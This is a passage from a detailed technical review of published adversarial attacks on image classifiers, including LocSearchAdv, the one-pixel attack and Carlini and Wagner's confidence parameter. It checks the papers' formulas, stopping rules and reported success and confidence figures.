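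The trial copies may also contain invalid pixels, because the method places no limit on p. The final image is always valid, but an attacker would have to submit the trial copies too, and a service that accepts only ordinary image files could not process any invalid ones. The AdverTorch code has the same problem. By default, it ranks the pixels using copies forced back into the valid range, but it first runs the uncorrected copies through the network.

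### What the wrap-around does to a pixel

Suppose the valid range is −1 to 1 and a colour value is 0.8. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.2, which is above the range, so the attack wraps it around to −0.8 by subtracting 2, the width of the range. If the product is below −1, the attack adds 2 instead.

In the workshop version, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan state that the wrap-around keeps pixel values closer to the originals than simple rounding would. But in the example, the wrap-around changes the original value by 1.6, while simple rounding would replace 1.2 with the nearest valid value, 1, and change the original by only 0.2.

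The same holds for every value that overflows. If v is the original value and the range runs from L to U, rounding changes v by U − v, whereas the wrap-around changes it by U − L − (r − 1)v. The method requires r to be at most 2 and L to be zero or less, so the wrap-around always changes the value by at least as much as rounding does. A mirror-image argument covers negative values.

They wrote "in an absolute sense", so perhaps they were comparing values without their signs. −0.8 would then match 0.8 exactly, and rounding to 1 would be slightly worse. But this doesn't work in general either, because a value of 1 becomes −0.5 after the wrap-around, while rounding leaves it at 1.

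The wrap-around produces the attack's largest changes. With a range of −1 to 1 and r = 1.5, a value between −2/3 and 2/3 stays within the range and moves by at most 0.33. Any value beyond those points wraps around to the other side of zero, a change of at least 1.5. Bright pixels therefore turn dark and dark pixels turn bright, while pixels close to zero hardly change.

The jump also moves the pixel in the opposite direction from the trial that selected it. For a value of 0.8 and a p of 5, the trial raises the value to 5, but the actual change lowers it to −0.8. If the true label's probability depended roughly linearly on the pixel's value and fell in the trial, the actual change would raise it. The attack's high success rates show that this isn't a serious obstacle in practice, possibly because a large jump in either direction disturbs the edges and textures that the network relies on. Neither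 version of the paper tests the attack with simple rounding, so the contribution of the wrap-around is unknown.

### Sort order and query count

Two other statements in the papers appear to be slips. The first is in how the attack chooses the five pixels. Each trial copy is scored by the probability of the true label, which the attack is supposed to reduce. But the printed algorithm sorts the copies from highest to lowest score and takes the first five, which would select the least useful pixels. According to the accompanying text, pixels that cause a larger decrease are more likely to be useful, so the intended order is clearly the opposite. The targeted version in the workshop paper has the same reversal. It is supposed to maximise the target's probability, but it sorts from lowest to highest.

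The mistake is probably only in the description, because an attack that picked the least useful pixels would be unlikely to fool a network on nearly every image. The AdverTorch code sorts the true label's probabilities from lowest to highest, which is the intended order. But it also uses this order for targeted attacks, where the order should be reversed.

That code also differs from the published method in a more important way. By default, it returns to the original image at the start of every round, so it never has more than five changed pixels at a time. The defaults also limit it to 10 rounds, with at most 128 candidates in each. An option that imitates the version in Foolbox, whose documentation lists the attack under *Score-based attacks*, keeps the changes from one round to the next. A poor result with the default settings would therefore be weak evidence that LocSearchAdv performs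 poorly as published.

The workshop paper's other slip is to say that the number of changed pixels gives a bound on the average number of times the attack queries the network. It is only a lower bound, since the attack tries every pixel before changing it, and it is of little use for estimating how many queries the attack makes. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attack makes 102 trial queries in the first round alone, while a successful attack on one of the networks changes only 33 pixels on average. On ImageNet, it makes about 5,000 queries in the first round, and the average number of changed pixels is between 200 and 280.

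The number of rounds gives a better estimate of the queries needed. If no pixel changes twice, 33 changed pixels mean about seven rounds. Each round after the first tries up to 605 candidates, from five squares of 121 pixels each. (The preprint gives a limit of 500 because it counts the squares as ten pixels wide rather than eleven.) A typical success on CIFAR-10 would therefore take at most about 3,700 queries. The same calculation gives about 31,000 for an ImageNet network on which the attack changed 216 pixels. The real numbers would be lower because the squares overlap and some candidates are recently changed pixels.

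*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives the only published query count among these sources, an average of 17,000 queries on CIFAR-10 at a 70% success rate. That rate matches the best results for targeted attacks, not those for untargeted ones. Successful targeted attacks changed too few pixels to need that many queries, so the average probably includes failed attempts, which run for all 150 rounds. The number of queries also rises with image size, because the first round tests a fixed share of the image. Bhagoji, He and colleagues were among those who soon proposed ways to make the number of queries independent of input size, in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

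### Error rates against FGSM

For the main comparison, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan trained Network-in-Network (NiN) and VGG networks on each of the small datasets, with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values passing between layers. For ImageNet, they used four VGG networks that others had already trained. The table shows some of the results.

| Data and network | Error before attack | Error after LocSearchAdv | Pixels changed | Error after FGSM |
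|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN without batch normalisation | 16.54% | 97.89% | 3.24% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-10, NiN with batch normalisation | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% | 70.69% |
| MNIST, NiN with batch normalisation | 0.33% | 91.42% | 2.24% | 1.65% |
| STL-10, NiN without batch normalisation | 35.47% | 52.65% | 1.17% | 87.16% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 0.43% | 85.51% |
| ImageNet, 19-layer VGG | 46.40% | 72.07% | 0.55% | 85.05% |

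The error rates after an attack include images that the network had already misclassified, which makes both attacks look stronger than they were. The effect is small on CIFAR-10, where the network without batch normalisation classified 83.46% of the images correctly before the attack. If its earlier errors remained errors, LocSearchAdv overturned 97.5% of those correct answers and FGSM 92.4%. The effect is large on ImageNet because VGG CNN-S misclassified more than half of the photographs before the attack. The error rate after LocSearchAdv was 93.59%, but the attack overturned about 85% of the network's correct answers. FGSM overturned about 65%.

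Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan conclude that their attack is more effective than FGSM, although it has no access to the gradients. It produced the higher error rate in 15 of their 18 comparisons, but did much worse in the other three. On the 19-layer ImageNet network, it overturned about 48% of the correct answers, while FGSM overturned 72%. On STL-10 without batch normalisation, it overturned little more than a quarter on either network, while FGSM overturned at least 80%. The images in both datasets are larger, so the 750-pixel limit and the small search squares may have made the attack less effective.

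FGSM's results also depend on its step size. The researchers started at 0.07 and raised the step until FGSM became competitive with their own attack, at 0.2. (This looks like 0.25 in the workshop paper, but the 5 is a footnote mark.) They note that larger steps produce more errors but also change the image more. The ranking of the two attacks therefore depends on the step chosen. On ImageNet they used a step of 1 because those networks take pixel values on a different scale.

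FGSM produced no adversarial examples on any of the four VGG networks with batch normalisation. The error rate of the CIFAR-10 network among them stayed at exactly 11.62%, although LocSearchAdv raised it to 97.51%. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attribute FGSM's difficulties to the regularising effect of batch normalisation. But it looks suspicious that every gradient step failed across a whole test set when trial and error worked. The gradients may have been useless to FGSM in this set-up, so these four comparisons are weak evidence that the local search is the better attack.

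Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also claim that LocSearchAdv adds less noise to an image, measured as the average absolute change over all colour values, including the unchanged ones. On the CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation, this average is 0.04 for LocSearchAdv and 0.20 for FGSM. Since LocSearchAdv changed only 3.24% of the pixels, their colour values must have changed by about 1.2 on average, six times as much as under FGSM. In ℓ2, the two attacks make changes of about the same size, roughly 12 for LocSearchAdv and 11 for FGSM. LocSearchAdv changes far fewer pixels, but whether it adds less noise depends on the norm.

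FGSM was much faster than LocSearchAdv because it only calculates a gradient instead of running hundreds or thousands of trials. On the same CIFAR-10 network, a successful attack took an average of 0.02 seconds with FGSM and 0.58 seconds with LocSearchAdv. On the 19-layer ImageNet network, the averages were 24 and 74 seconds.

### Which pixels it finds, and how well the errors carry over

The preprint compares the chosen pixels with a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how strongly the true label's probability responds to a small change in them. Computing the map requires gradients, which are unavailable to the attack. On ImageNet, the top 10% of pixels in the map contained more than 23% of the pixels that LocSearchAdv changed, compared with about 10% expected for randomly chosen pixels. The search evidently recovers some of the information in the gradients, but it is far from reconstructing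 the map, since up to 77% of the pixels it changed lie outside the top 10%.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan support the comparison with a significance test that assumes about 200 changed pixels are independent draws. They aren't, because the attack searches near the pixels it has just changed, and salient pixels may also be close together. The test therefore makes the result look more certain than it is, though an overlap of more than twice the chance level is still informative.

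To imitate an attacker who can't query the target, the researchers trained several variants of the CIFAR-10 NiN network with different learning rates, filter sizes or numbers of layers. Between 25% and 43% of the adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled the variants. The variants were similar to the original and performed the same task, so these figures are weak evidence about transfer to an unrelated system. They do suggest that most of the examples exploited something particular to the original network.

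Training on the altered images improved the networks' resistance to new attacks of the same kind by only 1 to 2% on average. The papers' explanation is that images with a few altered pixels don't represent the distribution of the original data. Neither paper gives the details of this training, such as how many altered images it used or whether the researchers made new ones as the network changed, so more thorough training might work. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest examining the queries instead, since an attacker has to submit many similar images in a row. *Blacklight* (2020) later presented a defence against query-based attacks.

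### Confidence in the wrong label

Both papers report the average confidence over all successful adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 NiN network without batch normalisation, it was 0.72 for LocSearchAdv and 0.93 for FGSM. On the four ImageNet networks, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.30 for LocSearchAdv and from 0.48 to 0.52 for FGSM. The average was higher for FGSM in all 14 comparisons in which both attacks had some success, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan point out this advantage.

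Part of the reason is that the attacks stop at different points. FGSM takes a fixed step, which can go far past the point where the label changes. LocSearchAdv checks the label after every five pixels and stops at the first error, so it can go past that point only by as much as the last five changes allow.

The objective doesn't reward confident errors either. The search lowers the true label's probability, however the rest is divided among the wrong labels. If the true label's probability falls to 0.05 on CIFAR-10, one wrong label might have the other 0.95, or all nine might have about 0.11 each. Both outcomes score the same, although the first is a very confident error and the second is close to a guess. With 1,000 classes, the probability can be spread across many more labels, which fits the low figures on ImageNet.

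Confidence also varied with the network. On CIFAR-10, the errors LocSearchAdv caused had an average confidence of 0.47 on the NiN network with batch normalisation and 0.72 on the one without, although the attack changed a similar share of pixels for both. The two VGG networks differed much less, at 0.74 and 0.77. The papers don't report confidence on unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of any figure comes from the attack and how much from a network that is confident in general. The averages for FGSM and LocSearchAdv also cover different sets of images, because each includes only that attack's successes.

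Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also tested larger values of k, which required the attack to push the correct label further down the network's ranking. These experiments used the CIFAR-10 NiN network without batch normalisation and the same settings as before.

| k | Top-k error before attack | Top-k error after attack | Confidence | Pixels changed | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.54% | 97.89% | 0.72 | 3.24% | 0.58 s |
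| 2 | 6.88% | 80.81% | 0.89 | 6.27% | 1.51 s |
| 3 | 3.58% | 70.23% | 0.90 | 6.78% | 1.72 s |
| 4 | 1.84% | 60.00% | 0.90 | 7.27% | 1.92 s |

As k rose from 1 to 4, the error rate fell to 60% while the average confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Most of the increase in confidence came between k = 1 and k = 2, when the number of changed pixels rose from about 33 to 64. A larger k doesn't require a confident error, because with k = 4 the true label could rank fifth in a near-tie, with the top label only slightly above 0.2. In practice, the search had to keep lowering the true label's probability after the first wrong label had overtaken it, and that wrong label apparently gained most of the probability the true label lost.

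This is the closest the two papers come to showing that changing a few more pixels can make an error more confident, but the evidence is indirect because the averages again cover only successful attacks. At k = 4 the attack succeeded on about 59% of the eligible images, compared with 97.5% at k = 1, and those 59% may have been images that the network was already prone to misclassify with high confidence. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to follow the same images past the first wrong label and record the confidence as the number of changed pixels grew.

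The targeted attacks in the workshop paper aim for one particular wrong label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed the objective so that the search tries to raise the target label's probability, and left the rest of the method as it was. They made each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the target in turn, using all images that the network did not already place in that class. The success rate averaged about 40% over the ten targets, ranging from 20.91% for frogs to 70.78% for aeroplanes and 71.60% for birds. Successful attacks changed between 2.57% and 6.70% of the pixels on average, depending on the target. The *Limited Queries* paper credits Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, but they ran these tests only on CIFAR-10.

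The average confidence of the targeted errors was between 0.66 and 0.78, close to the 0.72 of the untargeted attack on NiN without batch normalisation, though the paper doesn't specify which version of NiN it used for the targeted tests. The targeted attack directly raises the probability of one wrong label, but its errors were still not near-certain, most likely because the search still stopped as soon as the target ranked first.

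In its main form, LocSearchAdv thus minimised the true label's probability. The researchers measured the network's confidence in its errors but did not try to increase it. An attack designed to produce confident errors would have to raise one wrong label's probability and continue after the network's answer had changed. The targeted version raised one wrong label's probability but did not continue after the answer changed, while the untargeted version with larger k continued only until enough other labels had overtaken the true one.

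## The one-pixel attack and its reported confidence

In October 2017, a team at Kyushu University released *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which describes an attack that changes a single pixel and needs only the probabilities that the network returns. On CIFAR-10, the attack raises the probability of one chosen wrong label and can continue after that label becomes the most probable, a combination that LocSearchAdv lacked. The first version of the paper reported success on 73.8% of test images, with an average confidence of 98.7%. The last version reports a success rate of 68.36% and an average confidence of 73.22%. Most of the drop in confidence probably comes from a change in the rule for ending the search.

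### How the search works

Five numbers describe a one-pixel change: two coordinates and the red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions and each pixel can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. The attack searches them with differential evolution, a method that improves a group of candidate solutions by combining them with one another. In the last version of the paper, it works as follows on CIFAR-10:

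1. Create 400 random candidates, each consisting of five numbers.
2. For each candidate, make a "child" by combining three other candidates chosen at random.
3. Apply each child's change to the original image, run the result through the network and note the probability of the target label. This probability is the child's fitness.
4. Compare each child with the candidate it would replace, and keep the fitter of the two.
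5. Stop if the target label's probability exceeds 50%, or after 100 rounds. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In differential evolution, each child competes with only one existing candidate, so a single good solution can't quickly displace the rest. LocSearchAdv, by contrast, commits to five pixels in every round and builds on them. Su and colleagues expect differential evolution to get stuck less often than a greedy search, which matters when only one pixel may change. Differential evolution also needs no gradients, so it works on networks whose gradients can't be computed.

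The attack on ImageNet was untargeted. Its fitness was the probability of the true label, which the search tried to lower until it fell below 5%.

The attack draws its first colour values from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, so almost a third of them fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255. The method section gives no rule for bringing them back into range.

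All the attacks in the main CIFAR-10 experiments were targeted. The researchers tried to turn each image into each of the nine other classes, and counted an untargeted attack as successful if at least one attempt worked. According to an intermediate version of the paper, each adversarial image took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 network evaluations, depending on which of the three CIFAR-10 networks was attacked. This is several times the estimate of at most 3,700 for a typical LocSearchAdv success, and trying all nine targets would multiply it further.

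In the same intermediate version, the chosen pixel's colour values changed by an average of 100 to 115 on the 0-to-255 scale. Su and colleagues limit the number of pixels as a practical way to make the change harder to notice, but they don't expect the attack to evade detectors based on smoothing or reduced colour depth any better than other pixel-limited attacks.

### The plus sign in the formula

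The paper prints the rule for making a child as

xᵢ(g + 1) = x_r1(g) + F · (x_r2(g) + x_r3(g))

Here g is the round number, r1, r2 and r3 are the three randomly chosen candidates, and F is a scale factor of 0.5. Standard differential evolution has a minus sign inside the brackets.

The sign makes a large difference. Suppose the three candidates have red values of 100, 140 and 120. With a minus sign, the child's red value is 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. With a plus sign, it is 100 + 0.5 × 260 = 230.

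The minus sign also lets the search converge. When the candidates are spread out, their differences are large, so the search takes large steps. As the candidates move closer together, the steps shrink. With a plus sign and F = 0.5, three identical candidates would produce a child with every number doubled. If all three had a good pixel in column 20 of a 32-column image, the child's pixel would be in column 40, outside the image.

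The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The same team's follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), repeats it, but the explanation below the formula describes adding the scaled difference between two candidates. The attack's success also suggests that the software used the standard rule.

### Credit to Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan

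Su and colleagues name Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's paper as the only earlier work they know of that mentions changing a label with one pixel. They add that it used the idea only as a starting point for an attack on about 30 pixels, and that it did not measure the one-pixel attack systematically or give quantitative results. They present their own contribution as a dedicated search, success rates for several networks and an analysis of what one-pixel changes reveal about the boundaries between classes. They also question Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes have to add up for a network to fail.

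The remark about quantitative results fits the cited 2017 workshop version but not the December 2016 preprint, which includes the RandAdv results for single pixels. The one-pixel attack was still an advance because it searched for both the position and the colour of the pixel.

### From 98.7% to 73.22%

In the first version of the paper, a search ended once the target label's probability passed 99%. In the last version, the threshold for targeted attacks was 50%. This difference alone can greatly change the average confidence.

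Suppose that over four rounds a search raises the target's probability to 0.30, 0.62, 0.90 and 0.995 on one image. On a second image it reaches 0.20, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.70, and then makes no more progress. If the search stops once the probability passes 50%, it ends at 0.62 and 0.55, an average confidence of 0.585. If it stops only once the probability passes 99%, it ends at 0.995 on the first image and runs out of rounds at 0.70 on the second, an average of about 0.85. Under both rules, the attack succeeds on both images by changing one pixel in each, and the network is the same.

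The average of 98.7% therefore mostly reflects the target the researchers set for the search, but it also tells us something about the networks, because it could be so close to the threshold only if nearly all the successful searches reached it. For example, if those that passed 99% averaged 99.5% and the others averaged 70%, only about 3% can have fallen short. The 73.22% in the last version does not estimate how confident a one-pixel error can become, because most of those searches would have stopped too early to show this.

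The stopping rule doesn't explain why the success rate also fell, from 73.8% to 68.36%. In a targeted search, a child replaces a candidate only if it gives the target label a higher probability, so the best result never gets worse, and a search that has passed 50% would still succeed if it continued towards 99%. Something else must have differed, such as the networks or the images. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the first version used far fewer images, because the last version's rate is an average over three networks with 500 images each, which gives a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points.

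Other traces of revision remain in the last version. It gives a total of 36,000 adversarial images, but the CIFAR-10 experiments it describes add up to 22,500 attempts, many of which failed. Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey repeated an average confidence of 97.47% from an intermediate version, and readers who know the attack from that survey may still think it produces misclassifications with near-total confidence.

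The 50% threshold also affects the tests with more pixels. On the all-convolutional network (AllConv), the untargeted success rate rose from 68.71% with one pixel to 86.53% with three, while the average confidence stayed at about 79%. With five pixels, success was 86.34% and confidence 77.09%. (The text places the five-pixel test on AllConv, but a table caption in an intermediate version places it on NiN.) Extra pixels give the search more ways to pass 50%, but it doesn't need to raise the confidence any further after that. These results therefore can't show whether three or five pixels would allow more confident errors than one.

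Changing a single pixel can make a network misclassify at least some images with extreme confidence. Su and colleagues show a photograph of a dog that AllConv assigned to each of the nine other classes after different one-pixel changes, with approximately 100% confidence each time. They call such cases rare.

### Which images counted

The 68.36% figure comes from the Kaggle version of the CIFAR-10 test set, made for an online competition. Many of its 300,000 images have been rotated, clipped, blurred or given a few bad pixels. Su and colleagues chose it because images in practice may also contain unknown noise. But a blurred or damaged image may already be close to the boundary between two labels, which would make it easier to attack.

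They also kept images that the network had misclassified and treated its original prediction as the "true" label, so any change of prediction counted as a success. If the network had classified a cat as a dog, altering a pixel so that it predicted "cat" would count as a successful attack, even though the change corrected an error.

For comparison, the last version adds a test on the original CIFAR-10 images, restricted to those the network had classified correctly.

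| Network | Success, Kaggle set | Confidence, Kaggle set | Success, original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 79.40% | 22.60% |
| NiN | 72.85% | 75.02% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% | 31.40% |

The attack's average success rate on the original set was about 30%, less than half the rate on the Kaggle set. One pixel was enough for roughly a quarter to a third of the ordinary images that a network classified correctly. The resulting errors were typically far from certain. When the attack aimed directly for any wrong label, its average confidence was between 53.58% and 60.08%, depending on the network, and one average based on the targeted runs was 49.34%.

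The gap between the two sets reflects more than the image alterations. The original set excluded misclassified images, and a direct untargeted attack runs one search per image instead of nine. Either difference would lower the success rate even if the images were identical. The figures from the original set are still the better guide to what most readers would call a successful attack, because every success changed a correct classification to a wrong one.

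### ImageNet and the random-search comparison

For ImageNet, the researchers attacked AlexNet with 150 images, each scaled to 227 by 227 pixels, so one pixel was about 0.002% of an image. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the images, or about 24, with an average confidence of 22.91%. With so few images, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 23% from sampling error alone.

An intermediate version had reported 41.23% success at only 5.53% confidence. A new stopping rule can't fully explain this difference either, since a longer search would hardly turn so many successes into failures. The discussion in the last version still mentions the 5.53% figure.

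Su and colleagues attribute this low confidence to the objective, which only lowers the true label's probability and doesn't try to raise that of any particular wrong label. The stopping rule in the last version would have a similar effect. Once the true label falls below 5%, a wrong label can become the top prediction with little more than 5%.

They also describe the network's output as nearly uniform, which the figure doesn't establish. In a uniform distribution over 1,000 labels, each would have 0.1%. If the top label has 5.53%, at least 19 labels must share the probability, but the other 981 could have almost none.

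To check whether differential evolution helped, the researchers also tried random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle images. On AllConv, random search succeeded less often, but its successes had a higher average confidence, at 87.73% against 79.40%. This is probably because random search succeeds mainly on images where many different pixels and colours would work, and confident errors are easier to find on those images. Differential evolution also succeeds on harder images, which lower its average. For example, a method that fools three images at confidences of 90%, 90% and 60% averages 80%, while a weaker method that fools only the first two averages 90%. The higher average therefore doesn't make random search the better way to produce confident errors. The 50% threshold would also lower differential evolution's average, because it ends searches that could have reached a more confident error.

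A fairer comparison would use only the images that both methods fooled and give both the same number of queries, with no early stop.

### Five pixels with a penalty for visible changes

The 2018 paper allows five changed pixels but penalises large changes to their colours. Its fitness function, which the search tries to minimise, is

fitness = 0.25 · P + 0.75 · C, with C = (R + G + B) / 256

P is the probability of the label the network originally gave, and R, G and B measure how much the attack changes the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Lowering P from 0.10 to zero improves the fitness by 0.025. An increase of about 8.5 in R + G + B, or just under 3 levels per colour, would cancel that improvement. A more confident error therefore improves the fitness only if it requires little extra colour change.

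The search stops early only if the fitness falls below 0.007. Even with P at zero, this requires R + G + B to be below 2.4, less than one level per colour. The average change on the CIFAR-10 networks was between about 15 and 25 levels per colour, so stopping early must have been practically impossible. Su and colleagues report that the searches used the full 40,000 evaluations on average.

They attacked 500 images on each CIFAR-10 network and 250 on AlexNet. The table gives the results for F = 0.1, which led to smaller colour changes than F = 0.5 on every network.

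| Network | Success | Confidence | Average change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 71.86% | 90.30% | 20.44 |
| NiN | 77.64% | 99.92% | 14.76 |
| VGG16 | 56.49% | 67.36% | 22.98 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 31.87% | 14.88% | 2.36 |

The paper's abstract combines success rates and confidences from F = 0.5 (for example, 72.29% success at 88.68% confidence for AllConv) with colour changes from F = 0.1. No single run produced that combination, although success and confidence differ little between the two settings.

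The success rate on AllConv was well below the 86% of the earlier three-pixel test, even though the attack could change more pixels. The penalty limits how much it can change them, and the attack ran one search per image instead of nine. Average confidence was higher than in the one-pixel paper, although the objective never rewards a particular wrong label. Running every search to the end probably accounts for some of this. The extra pixels may have helped too, but the attack differed from the one-pixel attack in several ways, so the results don't separate the two effects.

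The reported confidence depended at least as much on the network as on the attack. The same method produced errors with near-certain confidence on NiN and moderate confidence on VGG16, although NiN may have been more confident in general. The attack also uses the network's prediction as the starting label, even when that prediction is wrong, so some successes may again have involved images the network had already misclassified.

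Su and colleagues also tried exchanging only positions or only colours between candidates, but neither helped much. They conclude that an effective change depends on a particular colour at a particular place, and that the same colour is of little use elsewhere in the image.

### How one pixel's influence spreads

*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) looked inside the networks to see how such a small change can reach the output. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. Vargas and Su compared these grids for the original and the altered image. At every position in a layer, they took the largest difference over all filters and called the result a propagation map. (The printed formula leaves out the absolute value, although the abstract speaks of absolute differences.)

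In a successful attack on ResNet, a much deeper kind of network than those in the 2017 tests, the difference began as a small spot and widened from layer to layer. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the feature map. Some spreading is inevitable, because a three-by-three filter passes a change on to all the neighbouring positions and the next layer passes it on again. More surprisingly, the change stayed strong as it mixed with the rest of the image.

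But the pixel's influence could spread strongly without changing the label. Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to places where the attack failed. In one image, its influence almost disappeared by the last layer. In another, the influence was as strong as in the successful attack, and confidence in the correct label fell from 99% to 52%. In a third, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

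They then ran 1,000 attacks on ResNet, of which 318 succeeded. Successful changes tended to lie closer to the centre of the image, where the object usually is. The average difference in each layer was very similar for successes and failures. The maps therefore show how one pixel can influence the whole network, but not why it changes the label in one image and not in another. The direction in which the responses move presumably matters as well as the size of the movement, and the maps record only the size.

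In a second experiment, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They took successful one-pixel changes, found in 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and reapplied each one at a different position in the same image. They counted only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly.

| Network | Original attack | Same change, random pixel | Same change, neighbouring pixel |
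|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| ResNet | 33% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

The last two columns give the share of successful changes that still worked after the move. About a third still worked after a shift to one of the eight neighbouring pixels, compared with 3 to 5% after a move to a random position. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the small regions of the image to which a filter responds, rather than in individual pixels. The results support the idea of vulnerable areas. Vargas and Su also describe neighbouring pixels as equally vulnerable, but about two thirds of the changes stopped working after a shift of a single pixel, so the exact position still matters a good deal. A filter gives different weights to different positions in its region, so even a small shift can alter its response.

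## When attackers aim for high confidence

In most of the few-pixel experiments, researchers measured confidence after the attack had finished. Security researchers had already made high confidence the goal of an attack in 2013, and the idea spread to deep networks through a single parameter in Carlini and Wagner's attack. High-confidence attacks are now a normal way to test some kinds of defence, but the usual robustness benchmarks don't include them.

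### Pushing an input deep into the wrong class

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied classifiers that separate malicious inputs, such as spam or infected PDF files, from legitimate ones. Such a classifier computes a score g(x) and labels the input malicious if the score is zero or higher. To evade it, an attacker only has to bring the score slightly below zero. Biggio and colleagues considered this a poor strategy, because the defender can defeat it by moving the threshold a little. Their attacker looks for the lowest score within a limit on the change:

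minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious input and d measures how far x is from it. Suppose one attack ends at a score of −0.01 and another at −2. If the defender starts treating everything above −0.1 as malicious, the first attack fails but the second still works. To stop the second, the defender would have to lower the threshold below −2, which would probably block many legitimate inputs.

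The distance depends on the application. For spam, it could be the number of words the attacker may change before the message loses its meaning, much like a pixel budget. The framework could therefore have combined sparse changes with confident errors from the start.

The search itself is ordinary gradient descent. It takes a step of fixed length that lowers the score, moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops improving. (The printed stopping test subtracts the new value from the old one in the wrong order, so it would end the search after the first successful step. This is presumably a slip.)

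An attack that seeks only the lowest score can end up at inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier's scores are unreliable, or get stuck there before it evades detection. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term, which they call mimicry, that rewards inputs resembling known legitimate examples. With mimicry, the attack may need more changes to reach the same score, but it is more likely to succeed. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, attacks on neural networks that classify PDF files did poorly without mimicry and very well with it, provided the attacker had perfect knowledge of the network.

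### The case against minimal changes

In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Fabio Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace it to the first work on adversarial examples for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how sensitive a network is, and the smallest change that flips the label is a good measure of that. But a security test has to assume an attacker who will use all the freedom available and has no reason to stop at the decision boundary.

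They also extend the 2013 objective to many classes. For an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises

Ω(x′) = max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) − f_k(x′)

within the distance limit, where k is the true class and f_l is the classifier's score for class l. If the scores are logits, this is the margin with its sign reversed, so two wrong labels may still share the lead. In the targeted version, the attacker maximises the target's lead over every other class, which does rule out such a tie.

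Biggio and Roli illustrate the argument with the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognise 28 kinds of object. They compared ordinary classifiers with one that rejects an image if its deep features, the values in the network's second-to-last layer, are too far from those of the training images. They plotted accuracy as they gradually raised the limit on the change, and call this plot a security evaluation curve. Rejection helped only while the changes were small. With larger changes, the features of the attacked images became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the images still looked nothing like it. A test that stopped at the smallest successful change would have made this defence look better than it was.

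An older case shows that a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and suggested that the detector's nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack then defeated nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to evade PDF detectors of this type.

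By 2018, surveys treated the two aims as separate kinds of attack. *Security Matters* (2018) distinguishes "least-cost" attacks, which must succeed with as little change as possible, from constrained attacks, which it judges by the classifier's confidence after the attacker makes the largest change allowed.

### The parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner's attack of August 2016 sits between these two kinds. For a target label t, it minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the loss

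f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Z_i is the logit of class i. The inner part is the strongest rival's logit minus the target's. Suppose κ is 5 and the target's logit is 6, with rivals at 4 and 1. The loss is 4 − 6 = −2, so the attack can still improve it by raising the target or lowering the rivals. Once the target leads by 5, the loss reaches −5 and stays there. A larger lead earns nothing more, and the attack works only on making the change smaller.

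The attack therefore looks for the smallest change that gives the target a lead of κ. Biggio and Roli's targeted attacker also considers this lead, but limits the size of the change and lets the lead grow as far as that limit allows. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes that with a high κ, Carlini and Wagner's attack no longer finds the smallest perturbation. This is true if "smallest" means the smallest change that flips the label, but the attack still looks for a small change among those that give the required lead.

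Carlini and Wagner chose a loss based on logits after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. With the most difficult target label for each image, the logit version always succeeded, while the same formula with probabilities succeeded only 18% of the time. Probabilities barely change when the network is nearly certain. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image but one half at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c, the weight on the loss, suited the whole search.

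Because κ is a gap between logits, the confidence it guarantees depends on the number of classes. The worst case is a target that leads all K − 1 rivals by exactly κ. Its probability is then

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−κ))

| Lead κ | Guaranteed confidence, 10 classes | Guaranteed confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 95.7% |
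| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

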